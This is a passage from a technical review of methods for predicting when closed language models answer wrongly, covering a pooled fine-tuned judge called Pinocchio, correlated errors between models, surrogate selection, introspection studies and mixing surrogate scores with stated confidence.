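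Removing the target model's name from the training prompts of the pooled judge that received only the letter lowered its AUROC slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the judge had learned apparently applied to all eight models. This fits the paper's other main finding, that a model has no consistent advantage in predicting its own errors.

### Pinocchio

Hayes and colleagues applied pooled training to current closed models in September 2026. Their judge, Pinocchio, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images as well as text. The prompt contains the benchmark's name, the answering model's name, the question and the answer, and ends with "Is the answer correct? (i) No (ii) Yes". The score comes from comparing the logits of "i" and "ii".

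The training set has 32,419 graded answers to questions from 20 benchmarks. Seven models supplied between 3,712 and 4,960 answers each: Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B. All answers to the same question went into the same split. Training took two to three hours on four GPUs.

More than half of the training answers (17,778) are to questions about images. Strong models now make few mistakes on many text benchmarks but still fail often on charts, diagrams and photographs, so the image questions provide the examples of errors that the judge needs to learn from. Adding the image data also made the judge better at scoring text answers when text examples were scarce. With 1,000 text examples, it raised the AUROC on text benchmarks from 0.730 to 0.789. With 2,500, the gain was 0.025.

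Hayes and colleagues compared several ways of scoring answers with the trained judge. On a validation split, the probability of the "i" or "ii" token had an AUROC of 0.859, while asking the judge to write a probability as a number gave only 0.749. A classifier on the judge's hidden states reached 0.878, and combining it with the token probability gave 0.884. Anyone who downloads the judge can read its hidden states, so they can get this small gain by training the extra classifier.

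On the main test, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the target models' raw verbalized confidence. The best single-pass baseline on the full test set combined verbalized confidence with response length and had an AUROC of 0.649.

### Which answers each AUROC covers

The paper reports several overall AUROCs for Pinocchio, and they come from different sets of answers and sometimes from different versions of the judge.

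| AUROC | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 0.862 | New answers from the seven source models, with no breakdown by model |
| 0.863 | The 1,953 answers in the comparison with verbalized confidence and the other baselines |
| 0.856 | New answers from the four strongest source models (Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi 3) |
| 0.878 | An earlier judge with three source models, tested on new answers from the same three |
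| 0.868 | 1,718 text-only answers in the comparison with the commercial model Jev |
| 0.859 | The validation split for comparing ways of reading the score |
| 0.896 | A separate split in the experiment on training-set size |
| 0.814 | The mean over thirteen models absent from training |
| 0.811 | Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 700 hard text questions |

The comparison of 0.863 with 0.610 appears to cover only three of the source models, since Hayes and colleagues list GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B when they break down the 1,953 answers by model. They also say they computed the baselines once and did not rerun them for newer targets. The 0.610 therefore probably does not measure the stated confidence of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, and *ConfidenceBench* found that some recent models state their confidence quite well. For the four strongest source models, the only baseline is response length,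 which scores 0.595 against Pinocchio's 0.856.

In one summary, Hayes and colleagues give the comparison as 0.88 against 0.65, which seems to pair the earlier three-source judge with a baseline from the main test. The like-for-like figures are 0.863 and 0.649.

### How much the benchmark name could explain

The 20 benchmarks differ widely in difficulty. The target models got 17% of the answers right on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, and 88% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. A judge can therefore rank many answers correctly just by recognizing which benchmark a question comes from.

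We can estimate the size of this effect from the paper's accuracy figures for each benchmark. Scoring every answer with the average accuracy on its benchmark would give an AUROC of about 0.75 over the whole test set. That score would beat every baseline in the comparison, even though it ignores both the question and the answer. Pinocchio's prompt includes the benchmark name, which the baselines did not have.

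Within single benchmarks, where the name is no help, Pinocchio's average AUROC was 0.793. The range was wide.

| Benchmark | Content | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Regularly updated mathematics, coding and reasoning | 0.958 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.773 |
| HLE | Expert-level questions from many fields | 0.766 |
| ChemBench | Chemistry | 0.671 |
| GPQA | PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology | 0.653 |
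| HLE, image questions | Expert-level questions with images | 0.557 |

Each benchmark contributed only 58 to 125 answers, so these figures are rough. A second breakdown in the paper gives 0.616 for HLE instead of 0.766. For the physician asking about two medications, the AUROC on ChemBench or GPQA is probably a better guide than 0.863, because the physician's questions all come from one field.

The telehealth simulation by Hayes and colleagues shows how much mixing datasets can raise AUROC. They report an AUROC of 0.898 on answers from ChemBench, MMMU, HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA combined, although Pinocchio's AUROC on the main test was at most 0.773 on each of the five. They describe the simulation as illustrative and not a clinical study.

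Removing both the benchmark name and the model name lowered the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the model name lowered it to 0.850, so most of the loss came from removing the benchmark name. Ordinary questions, such as a patient's, don't belong to a benchmark, so 0.813 is the better estimate for ordinary use. Even that figure comes from a mixture of benchmarks whose questions often reveal which one they belong to.

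There is evidence that Pinocchio didn't just memorize the accuracy on each benchmark. Hayes and colleagues retrained it four times, leaving out five benchmarks each time. The average AUROC was 0.875 on the excluded benchmarks and 0.877 on the included ones. Pinocchio could not have memorized the accuracy on the excluded benchmarks, though it could still have inferred from the questions that some were harder than others.

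### Questions on which the models disagreed

Hayes and colleagues separately tested whether Pinocchio uses the answer at all. They kept the 397 questions that at least one source model answered correctly and at least one answered incorrectly, which left 2,389 answers. They measured the AUROC within each question. A score based only on the question, or on the benchmark, would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 here.

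Pinocchio's average was 0.726, so it does use the answer, but the 0.863 overstates how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. This test is also closer to what a user needs when choosing between replies from several models.

The model name could have helped even here, because stronger models are right more often. To check this, the researchers gave Pinocchio each answer under the name of a different source model, and the AUROC was still 0.705. The writing style didn't change, however, so some of the 0.705 may come from Pinocchio recognizing a strong model's typical way of answering rather than judging the answer's content.

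Another of their tests is harder to interpret. When they left the question blank, the AUROC fell only to 0.805, and from this they conclude that the judge uses the answer as well as the question. But they changed only the question field, so the benchmark name apparently stayed in the prompt, and knowing the benchmark alone gives an AUROC of about 0.75.

Pinocchio depends little on obvious expressions of doubt. Removing words such as "maybe" and "I think" from the answers hardly changed the AUROC, and inserting them lowered it by 0.006 or 0.0185 (the paper gives two conflicting figures). However, Hayes and colleagues found that the judge is weakest on the hardest benchmarks, where even right answers contain many qualifications. On HLE, more than half of the few right answers scored below 0.2.

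### Models that Pinocchio had never scored

Labels for a new closed model are expensive, so the most useful claim about Pinocchio is that it works on models absent from its training data. Hayes and colleagues tested it on thirteen such models without retraining and found a mean AUROC of 0.814. Eight of the models were open, with AUROCs from 0.793 to 0.828, and the other five were closed.

| Closed model | AUROC, Pinocchio | AUROC, response length |
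|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.863 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.583 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.807 | 0.669 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.804 | 0.633 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.783 | 0.671 |

GPT-6 Astra came out after Hayes and colleagues had trained the judge, so its answers can't have influenced the training. The figure is based on 380 answers, and if about half of them were right, its 95% interval is roughly 0.76 to 0.85. Pinocchio didn't need training data from the same developer's models to do well on a target. It did best on Gemini 3.1 Pro, although none of its source models came from Google, and worst on Claude Opus 4.6, despite training on two other Claude models.

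These figures have the same weakness as the main result, because the test answers again came from a mixture of benchmarks. Hayes and colleagues mention omitting only the model name for unseen models, so the judge may still have received the benchmark name. For Claude Opus 4.6, response length alone reached 0.671, only 0.11 below Pinocchio.

The choice of source models made a large difference. Hayes and colleagues trained the judge on three pools and tested each version on the same eleven unseen models.

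| Source models | Training answers available | Mean AUROC on eleven unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| The four strongest | 19,505 | 0.649 |
| The same four and GPT-5-mini | 24,089 | 0.778 |
| All seven | 32,419 | 0.814 |

Adding GPT-5-mini's answers made the training set about a quarter larger and raised the judge's AUROC by 0.129. The larger amount of data can't easily explain this gain, because in a separate experiment on training-set size, 5,000 answers were enough to reach 96% of the full set's performance. More likely, weaker models make different kinds of mistakes, which are rare in training data from only the strongest models. The improvement was especially large for weaker targets such as Mistral 7B, so a judge meant only for the strongest closed models might gain less from weaker models' answers.

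An earlier experiment with three source models supports the same conclusion. Judges trained on one source had a mean AUROC of 0.712 on the other two, while judges trained on two sources had a mean of 0.843 on the third, with a lower score of 0.790 on Qwen3.5-397B. The paper also compares the single-source judges with a judge trained on all three sources, which scored 0.878, but that judge was tested on models whose answers it had trained on.

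### What a user can expect in practice

Hayes and colleagues calculated what share of answers a user could accept without checking. If at most 10% of the accepted answers could be wrong, the user could accept 27% to 35% of all answers, depending on the target model. With a 5% limit, as in the hospital example, the user could accept 14% to 21%. These targets got only about half of the test questions right, and a user with easier questions could accept more.

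They also estimated how much work the score saves when people review the least confident answers first and correct the errors they find. Reaching 95% accuracy this way required reviewing 79% of the answers, against 100% in random order, which they report as a saving of 21%. The figure for random order looks too high. If 47% of the answers are wrong, reviewing a random 89% leaves about 5% of all answers wrong, so the real saving is about ten percentage points. A score that ranked every wrong answer below every correct one would require reviewing 42%.

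Of the 1,953 test answers, 48 were wrong but scored above 0.9. Many of these were about images, and were plausible and well written but didn't match the picture. Another 68 answers were right but scored below 0.1, and many of these were very short or in an unusual format.

Pinocchio also receives only part of a long answer. Hayes and colleagues cut questions to 1,500 characters and answers to 800 (roughly 130 words). The AUROC was 0.790 with a limit of 200 characters, 0.863 with 800, and 0.869 with either 1,600 or 3,000, so 800 characters were enough for most of their benchmark answers. They may not be enough for a four-page report with one wrong date on the third page, because the judge would never receive the date. Pinocchio could not locate errors within an answer either. When Hayes and colleagues used it to score single steps of a chain of reasoning, the AUROC was 0.53.

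The method also needs tasks that someone can grade, either against a reference answer or with a rubric. It suits exam questions, short facts and database queries better than advice, summaries or strategy, where two competent graders may disagree. Pinocchio's training data is only in English. GPT-5-mini, which graded the answers on five benchmarks, was also one of the source models, so it graded some of its own answers. An audit found problems in only 18 of 12,972 labels.

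Hayes and colleagues advise users to test the released judge on labeled answers from their own application before relying on it, and to recalibrate or further fine-tune it depending on the result.

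## Choosing the surrogate

A surrogate can help predict another model's errors because language models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose the target answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, and the user sets aside the answers to the 50 questions on which the surrogate is least confident. If those include 16 of the 20 errors, the target's accuracy on the other 50 is 46/50, or 92%. If the two models' errors are unrelated, each half contains about ten errors, and accuracy stays at about 80%.

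Which surrogate works best depends on how its errors relate to the target's, and on whether the uncertainty score measures the difficulty of the question or disagreement with the target's answer.

### How often models fail on the same questions

To measure shared errors, Shrivastava and colleagues marked each model's answers right or wrong and correlated the marks. A correlation of 0 means unrelated errors. GPT-4's marks had a correlation of 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's, but only 0.19 with Llama 2 13B's. Combined with the models' average accuracies, these correlations imply that GPT-4 was right on about 88% of the questions that Llama 2 70B answered correctly and 53% of those it missed. For Llama 2 13B, the two shares are 82% and 66%, much closer to GPT-4's overall accuracy of 73.5%. In practice, a surrogate separates GPT-4's right and wrong answers less well than this, because a user knows only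 how confident the surrogate was, not whether it was right.

Part of the 0.39 correlation probably comes from mixing easy and hard subjects. GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B both got 91% on US foreign policy, but 48% and 24% on abstract algebra. If the researchers pooled all twelve question sets, differences between subjects account for roughly a fifth to a quarter of the correlation. A user whose questions all come from one field would probably see a lower correlation.

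Shrivastava and colleagues found that surrogates with a higher correlation generally worked better. But they compared only a handful of models, and Llama 2 13B was also the least accurate of them, so the effect of shared errors can't be separated from the effect of accuracy.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used recorded answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

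| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if models picked wrong options at random | Average observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who write exam questions try to make some wrong options tempting. Whether the question or the models' training caused the agreement makes little difference for a surrogate, because it supports the target's wrong answer either way.

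Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models went with higher agreement. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture about 8. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where sharing a developer added only 2 points. Their estimates for Helm imply that two models of average accuracy choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while two models that are both one standard deviation above average do so 74% of the time. A strong open model from another company may therefore still repeat many of a strong closed model's mistakes.

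Model names are also an unreliable guide to similarity. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

### How closely an open model tracks a closed one

Two models can give the same answer with very different confidence. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. For each question they computed each model's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability of "yes" to its probability of "no". Probabilities of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", for example, give log-odds of ln 9, or about 2.2. The researchers defined prediction fidelity as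 the squared correlation (r²) between two models' log-odds, which is 1 when one model's log-odds predict the other's perfectly and 0 when the two have no linear relationship.

| Models compared | Prediction fidelity |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o | 0.852 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B | 0.795 |
| Five smaller open models with one another (median) | 0.650 |
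| The same five with models reached through an API (median) | 0.669 |

Models from the same family did not always match each other more closely. Llama 3.3 70B tracked GPT-4o slightly better than GPT-4.1 did, and Qwen2.5 0.5B tracked every other model poorly, including the larger Qwens. Based on the median of 0.669, open models seem to track closed models about as well as they track one another. But judging by the counts, the API group appears to include three large Llama models, which are also open, so this only partly tests closed targets.

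Much of the agreement between models' log-odds came from the models giving the same answers. If two models answer the same yes/no questions correctly, their log-odds fall into two clusters and the correlation is high, even if their confidence is unrelated within each cluster. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their correct answer, the median correlation over all pairs fell from 0.718 to 0.498 for "yes" questions and 0.407 for "no" questions. On questions that both models answered correctly, it was only about 0.2. A surrogate can therefore give the same answers as the target and still poorly predict the target's confidence.

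The match between surrogate and target also varied by task. Median fidelity was 0.718 on BoolQ but 0.224 on WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test in which the model chooses which of two words fits a sentence. Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring the match instead of assuming it, but this is easy only when the target returns token probabilities. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because they couldn't get these probabilities, and users most need surrogates for models like these.

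A user of a closed-weight model can measure how strongly its errors correlate with a surrogate's by grading both models' answers to the same questions. With 200 questions, a correlation near 0.39 has a standard error of about 0.06. That is precise enough to distinguish a surrogate like Llama 2 70B from one like Llama 2 13B, but not to tell apart two similar candidates.

### Difficulty scores and disagreement scores need different surrogates

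Two kinds of score place conflicting requirements on the surrogate. If the score is the surrogate's confidence in its own answer, the surrogate should have difficulty with the same questions as the target, but if the score depends on whether the surrogate would have given the target's answer, the surrogate should be right where the target is wrong.

Suppose again that the target gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. Surrogates A and B each get 30 wrong. A shares most of the target's errors, while B's errors are unrelated to the target's. Assume that each surrogate is confident exactly when it is right. Assume also that when a surrogate and the target are both wrong, they choose the same option 60% of the time, which is the Helm average.

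| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the target's 20 wrong answers | 16 | 6 |
| Errors among the target's 80 right answers | 14 | 24 |
| AUROC, surrogate's confidence in its own answer | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| AUROC, agreement with the target's answer | 0.67 | 0.76 |

B's confidence does not predict the target's errors, but B is the better choice for checking answers because it correctly answers 14 of the 20 questions that the target missed. A surrogate that answered all 100 questions correctly with full confidence would have an AUROC of 0.5 as a difficulty score and 1 as a disagreement score.

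Shared wrong answers weaken only the disagreement score. The difficulty score depends on how unsure the surrogate is, regardless of which wrong option it prefers. For the 2023 pairing of GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, the disagreement score's estimated AUROC falls from 0.67 if the models choose the same wrong option half the time to 0.63 at 60% and 0.58 at 74%. If strong models are converging on the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues suspect, checking one model's answers against another's will become less useful.

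They also showed this problem in practice by using one model's answers as the answer key to grade the others. Each grading model overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and the effect was often larger for models from its own developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked them wrong wherever they were right and it was not. An open surrogate for a leading closed model is normally weaker than the closed model, so many of its disagreements will be false alarms. The same concern applies to cross-model perplexity, which Gorbett and Jana tested almost entirely with verifiers stronger than the generator.

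### What is lost by not reading the target

No surrogate method has access to the target's internal signals. If those signals contain information about the target's errors that is unavailable from outside the model, no surrogate can fully replace them. *Generalized Correctness Models* tested for such information with two open models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. It fine-tuned each model to predict its own correctness on MMLU, and then the other's. In one version the predictor received only the question, and in the other it also received the target's full response.

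| Target | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When both models saw Llama's response as well as the question, Qwen predicted Llama's errors much better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subject, since it got 83.5% of the MMLU questions right and Llama got 78.3%. Showing the models only the question is the fairer test of private knowledge, because a stronger model can't use its knowledge to check an answer it hasn't seen.

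Averaging over both targets cancels the difference in strength, because each model appears once as the insider and once as the outsider. With the question alone, the insiders' average AUROC was 0.755 and the outsiders' was 0.743. This gap of about 0.01 is roughly the size of the sampling error with 3,500 test questions. A smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, had the same gap. With the response included, the outsiders were slightly ahead in both pairs.

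Fine-tuning might have hidden some private knowledge, so the researchers also asked five small models, without fine-tuning them, whether an answer was correct. Qwen3-8B judged the answers of the other four models better than those models judged their own, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84. It did worst on its own answers, at 0.794. Mistral 7B was the weakest judge of every model's answers, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.63. So even among open models of similar size, the choice of surrogate can determine whether an untrained judge is useful. A second set of untrained results in the paper gives lower figures for some of the same pairs of judge and answering model, so the exact levels are uncertain. The scores quoted here are much higher than those of Gorbett and Jana's untrained verifiers, which received only the letter of the chosen option.

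### Evidence that models know something about themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion on a different task. They asked models to predict simple properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without writing the answer first. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behavior and GPT-4o on the same kind of examples of Llama's behavior. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. In the other direction, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2% after 10,000 training examples, so more data did not close the gap.

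Another experiment changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without retraining it to predict its own behavior. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7%. This is hard to explain if the model had only memorized facts about itself.

Models could not predict properties of their own long answers, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own changes with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

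*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for why a model may predict itself better than a second model does. If the two differ in training data or design, the second may predict the first less well because it works differently, even if the first has no access to its own internal state. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict each other in both directions, which rules out one model simply being a better predictor, but not this explanation. If this explanation is right, a surrogate very similar to the target would predict it almost as well as the target predicts itself.

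The same disagreement exists for correctness. According to Binder and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found mixed but generally positive evidence that models about as capable as GPT-3 predicted their own knowledge better than other models did.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared probes on a model's own hidden states with a classifier that received only an OpenAI text embedding of the question, which contains no information about the answering model. They trained both on TriviaQA. The embedding classifier did better on new TriviaQA questions for five of the six models, but the probes usually did better on other kinds of factual question, often by a wide margin. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.880 on which country a city belongs to, against 0.672 for the embedding classifier, and 0.770 against 0.568 on Olympic medal winners.

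The comparison doesn't show how well another language model's hidden states would have worked. An embedding model learns which texts are similar in meaning, while a large language model also stores facts and may represent how obscure a city is. The two classifiers also differed, which may explain some of the probe's advantage on new datasets. The probe used only the difference between the average vectors of right and wrong answers, so it had little room to fit quirks of TriviaQA, whereas the embedding classifier learned a separate weight for each of 3,072 numbers.

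### What would reconcile the findings

Much of the conflict arises because predicting a property of a model's answer is a different task from predicting whether the answer is correct. Binder and colleagues note in a footnote that the properties they tested are simple functions of the model's answer, whereas correctness depends on the truth, to which the model has no direct access. A model may be able to work out internally that it would say "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, but it can't learn from this that the capital is Canberra. Another model that is given the answer doesn't have to predict it and needs only knowledge of the subject, which a stronger model has more of.

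Private knowledge could still matter when the predictor receives only the question. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) divides the information in a model's hidden state into a public part, such as the topic of the question, which any model can work out, and a private part, such as whether that model recalled the fact.

Averages over a whole test set can hide private knowledge. Suppose two models are both right on 75 of 100 questions, both wrong on 13, and split on the other 12, with each model right on six. An outsider with perfect public information would know which questions are easy, hard or disputed, but not which model is right on each disputed one. The outsider's AUROC for either model would be about 0.99. Perfect private knowledge would raise that only to 1, although on the 12 disputed questions alone it would raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 1. Real predictors are far less accurate, but averaging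 can hide their private knowledge in the same way. The 0.01 advantage in the question-only test is therefore consistent with no private knowledge, and also with private knowledge that matters on only a few questions.

An experiment to settle this would have to use open models, because researchers need access to the target's hidden states. They could train the same simple probe on the target's hidden states, another language model's hidden states and a text embedding. They could then compare the three probes on unfamiliar kinds of question, and separately on questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. If the probe on the target's hidden states outperformed the one on the embedding but not the one on the other model's hidden states, a good surrogate would be enough.

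*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) suggests that a surrogate might miss some information in the closed model's hidden states. The paper studied models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. A probe used the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer to predict whether the answer would be right, and was tested on answers that had not yet stated a result by that point. It reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a word-count classifier on the same text. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the gap of 0.118 has a wide interval, from 0.032 to 0.206. A fine-tuned language model that read the text did better than the word counts, and across different questions the hidden states did not beat every text-based predictor. The paper still found a signal in the hidden states that distinguished between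 two answers to the same question.

The loss from using a surrogate therefore seems small when the surrogate reads the full response. Liu and colleagues also found almost no difference between probes on a surrogate's hidden states and probes on the target's own. The loss is probably larger when the score uses only the question and the questions differ from the training data. None of these experiments covers a closed model that hides its reasoning, so the loss in that case is unknown.

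### Size, family, version and cost

A larger surrogate is usually a better judge of answers it reads because it has more knowledge. *Generalized Correctness Models* fine-tuned three sizes of Gemma 3 to judge answers from Gemma 3 27B. The 4B model classified 79.4% of the answers correctly, the 12B model 81.2% and the 27B model 82.5%. Since 78.8% of the answers were right, the 4B model was barely better than calling every answer right. Training data can make up for size. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on pooled answers from eight models, classified 83.6% correctly.

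Size is a less reliable guide for a question-only probe. Zhu and colleagues found that the match between the surrogate's vectors and the target's errors matters more. For a score based on the surrogate's own confidence, the surrogate should be about as accurate as the target, which usually means using the strongest open model the user can run.

There is little evidence on whether base or chat versions make better surrogates. Llama 2 70B's base version predicted its own errors better than the chat version did, with an AUROC of 0.738 against 0.723 and a calibration error of 0.148 against 0.226, but the two performed similarly as surrogates for other models. On BoolQ, Chlenski and colleagues found that the probabilities separated "yes" questions from "no" questions only in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. A base model may therefore need example questions in the prompt, like those Shrivastava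 and colleagues used, before its probabilities are useful. For scoring the text of an answer, a chat version is probably safer, because a base model may assign low probability to an assistant's phrasing, but the experiments covered here don't compare the two on this task.

Memory is often the main limit on the surrogate's size. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8B model take about 16 GB and fit on one good graphics card. A 70B model's weights take about 140 GB and need several. The scoring methods also differ in how many times the user has to run the surrogate and how many graded answers they require.

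| Choice | Surrogate's confidence in its own answer | Token probabilities of the target's answer | Probe on hidden states | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Close to the target in accuracy | As accurate as possible, ideally more accurate than the target | Try several sizes, since larger is not reliably better | 8B can be enough with pooled training answers; larger models know more |
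| Family | One that fails on the same questions; the same family may help | A different developer and base architecture, to reduce shared mistakes | Whichever does best on graded answers | Subject knowledge matters more than family |
| Base or chat | Either, but give a base model example questions | Probably chat, for closer wording | Little evidence either way | Chat, because it has to follow a yes/no instruction |
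| Running cost | One run per question, reusable for every target | One run per answer | One run per answer, or per question if the probe ignores the answer | One run per answer |
| Graded answers needed | None, except to test the score | None, except to test the score | A few hundred | Thousands, unless the user downloads a trained judge |

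## Combining surrogate scores with the target's own signals

A user can combine the target's verbalized confidence, or the agreement among several of its answers, with a surrogate's score. This takes little extra compute when the surrogate is small, and it helps when the two signals are wrong on different answers.

### The mixture rule

Shrivastava and colleagues combined the two signals in a weighted average:

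mixed score = (1 − *a*) × target's verbalized confidence + *a* × surrogate's score

The surrogate has no influence at *a* = 0 and is the only influence at *a* = 1. The table applies two weights to four answers, three with a stated confidence of 0.9 and one with 0.8.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Surrogate's score | Mixed score, *a* = 0.001 | Rank | Mixed score, *a* = 0.4 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
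| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90005 | 1 | 0.920 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.89965 | 2 | 0.760 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.89940 | 3 | 0.660 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80019 | 4 | 0.876 | 2 |

With *a* = 0.001, the surrogate can only reorder answers to which the target gave the same confidence, which Shrivastava and colleagues call tie-breaking. The fourth answer stays last, although the surrogate is almost certain of it. With *a* = 0.4, the fourth answer rises to second place. It passes the third answer at a weight of about 0.13, the second at 0.19 and the first at 0.71. If the target states its confidence in whole percentages, any weight below about 0.0099 preserves the target's ordering.

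In the 2023 experiment, the surrogate's score was its confidence in its own answer. The same rule works with other surrogate scores if higher values mean "more likely right", so a user would first have to convert a measure such as Gorbett and Jana's cross-model perplexity.

### What mixing added for GPT-4

The table shows averages over the twelve multiple-choice sets, in percent, with Llama 2 70B as the surrogate. The self-consistency method, from Xiong and colleagues (2023), samples GPT-4 five times per question and combines the confidences stated in the samples.

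| Score for GPT-4's answers | Coverage-accuracy AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80.5 | 65.0 |
| Surrogate | 82.1 | 65.7 |
| Stated confidence, surrogate breaks ties | 83.0 | 69.2 |
| Mixture of stated confidence and surrogate | 83.4 | 69.9 |
| Self-consistency | 82.8 | 71.9 |
| Mixture of self-consistency and surrogate | 84.6 | 74.1 |

The surrogate alone barely improved GPT-4's AUROC, but the mixture raised it by about five points. For Claude-v1.3, the mixture raised the coverage-accuracy AUC from 73.5 to 77.2, compared with 76.3 for the surrogate alone. For GPT-3.5, whose stated confidence was close to random, mixing added almost nothing to the surrogate.

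Shrivastava and colleagues present the mixture as better than self-consistency, but it was 0.6 points better on coverage-accuracy AUC and 2.0 points worse on AUROC. The mixture seems to have done better at the top of the ranking, which affects coverage-accuracy AUC most, and self-consistency better over the rest. The mixture needs only one call to GPT-4, so it may still be the better value.

The second signal can also come from another closed model. Mixing GPT-4's stated confidence with Claude-v1.3's raised GPT-4's coverage-accuracy AUC by 2.1 points. A user with access to two closed APIs could do this without running an open surrogate, though it takes one call to each.

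### How the researchers chose the weight

Shrivastava and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 and kept those with the best average AUC, which were 0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for Claude-v1.3. They report results on test-set questions, and the paper describes no separate validation set. They apparently chose the weights on the same questions they reported results on, so the AUC of 83.4 is probably slightly too high as an estimate for new questions.

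The error is likely to be small. Tie-breaking uses a tiny weight that needs no tuning, and it reached 83.0, so tuning added at most 0.4 of the 2.9 points that the mixture gained over stated confidence. There is still evidence that a surrogate helps GPT-4, but the evidence that a weight of 0.4 is better than a tiny one is weak. Using tie-breaking instead of the mixture also reduces the lead over self-consistency on coverage-accuracy AUC from 0.6 points to 0.2.

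The mixture also used Llama 2 70B as the surrogate because that model performed best. With Llama 2 13B instead, the mixture kept 66% of the gain, or about 1.9 points.

### How much tie-breaking can add

Tie-breaking leaves every pair of answers with different stated confidences in the same order, so its effect on AUROC is easy to calculate:

gain in AUROC = share of right-wrong pairs that are tied × (surrogate's AUROC on those pairs − 0.5)

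GPT-4's AUROC rose by a little over 0.04. If about 30% of the pairs were tied, the surrogate must have had an AUROC of about 0.65 on those pairs, which is close to its overall AUROC.

Ties remain common in newer models, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes. If Dai and Wang's figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro came from a single set of questions, about 45% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer would be tied at a stated confidence of 100. Breaking those ties with a surrogate that has an AUROC of 0.65 on them would add about 0.07 to Gemini's AUROC. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but given this estimate, tie-breaking still seems worth testing on models that overuse the top score.

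Tie-breaking can do worse than using the target's token probabilities alone when the stated confidence is poor but has few ties. With Llama 2 70B as the target, stated confidence had a coverage-accuracy AUC of 62.4 and token probabilities had 73.1. Breaking ties with the token probabilities gave only 71.5, because they affected only the order of answers with the same stated confidence.

### When the target repeats the same mistake

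Self-consistency is a stronger signal than stated confidence for some models, but it can't detect an error that the target makes every time. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". It named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea, the right answer, once. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral, named Rea all ten times.

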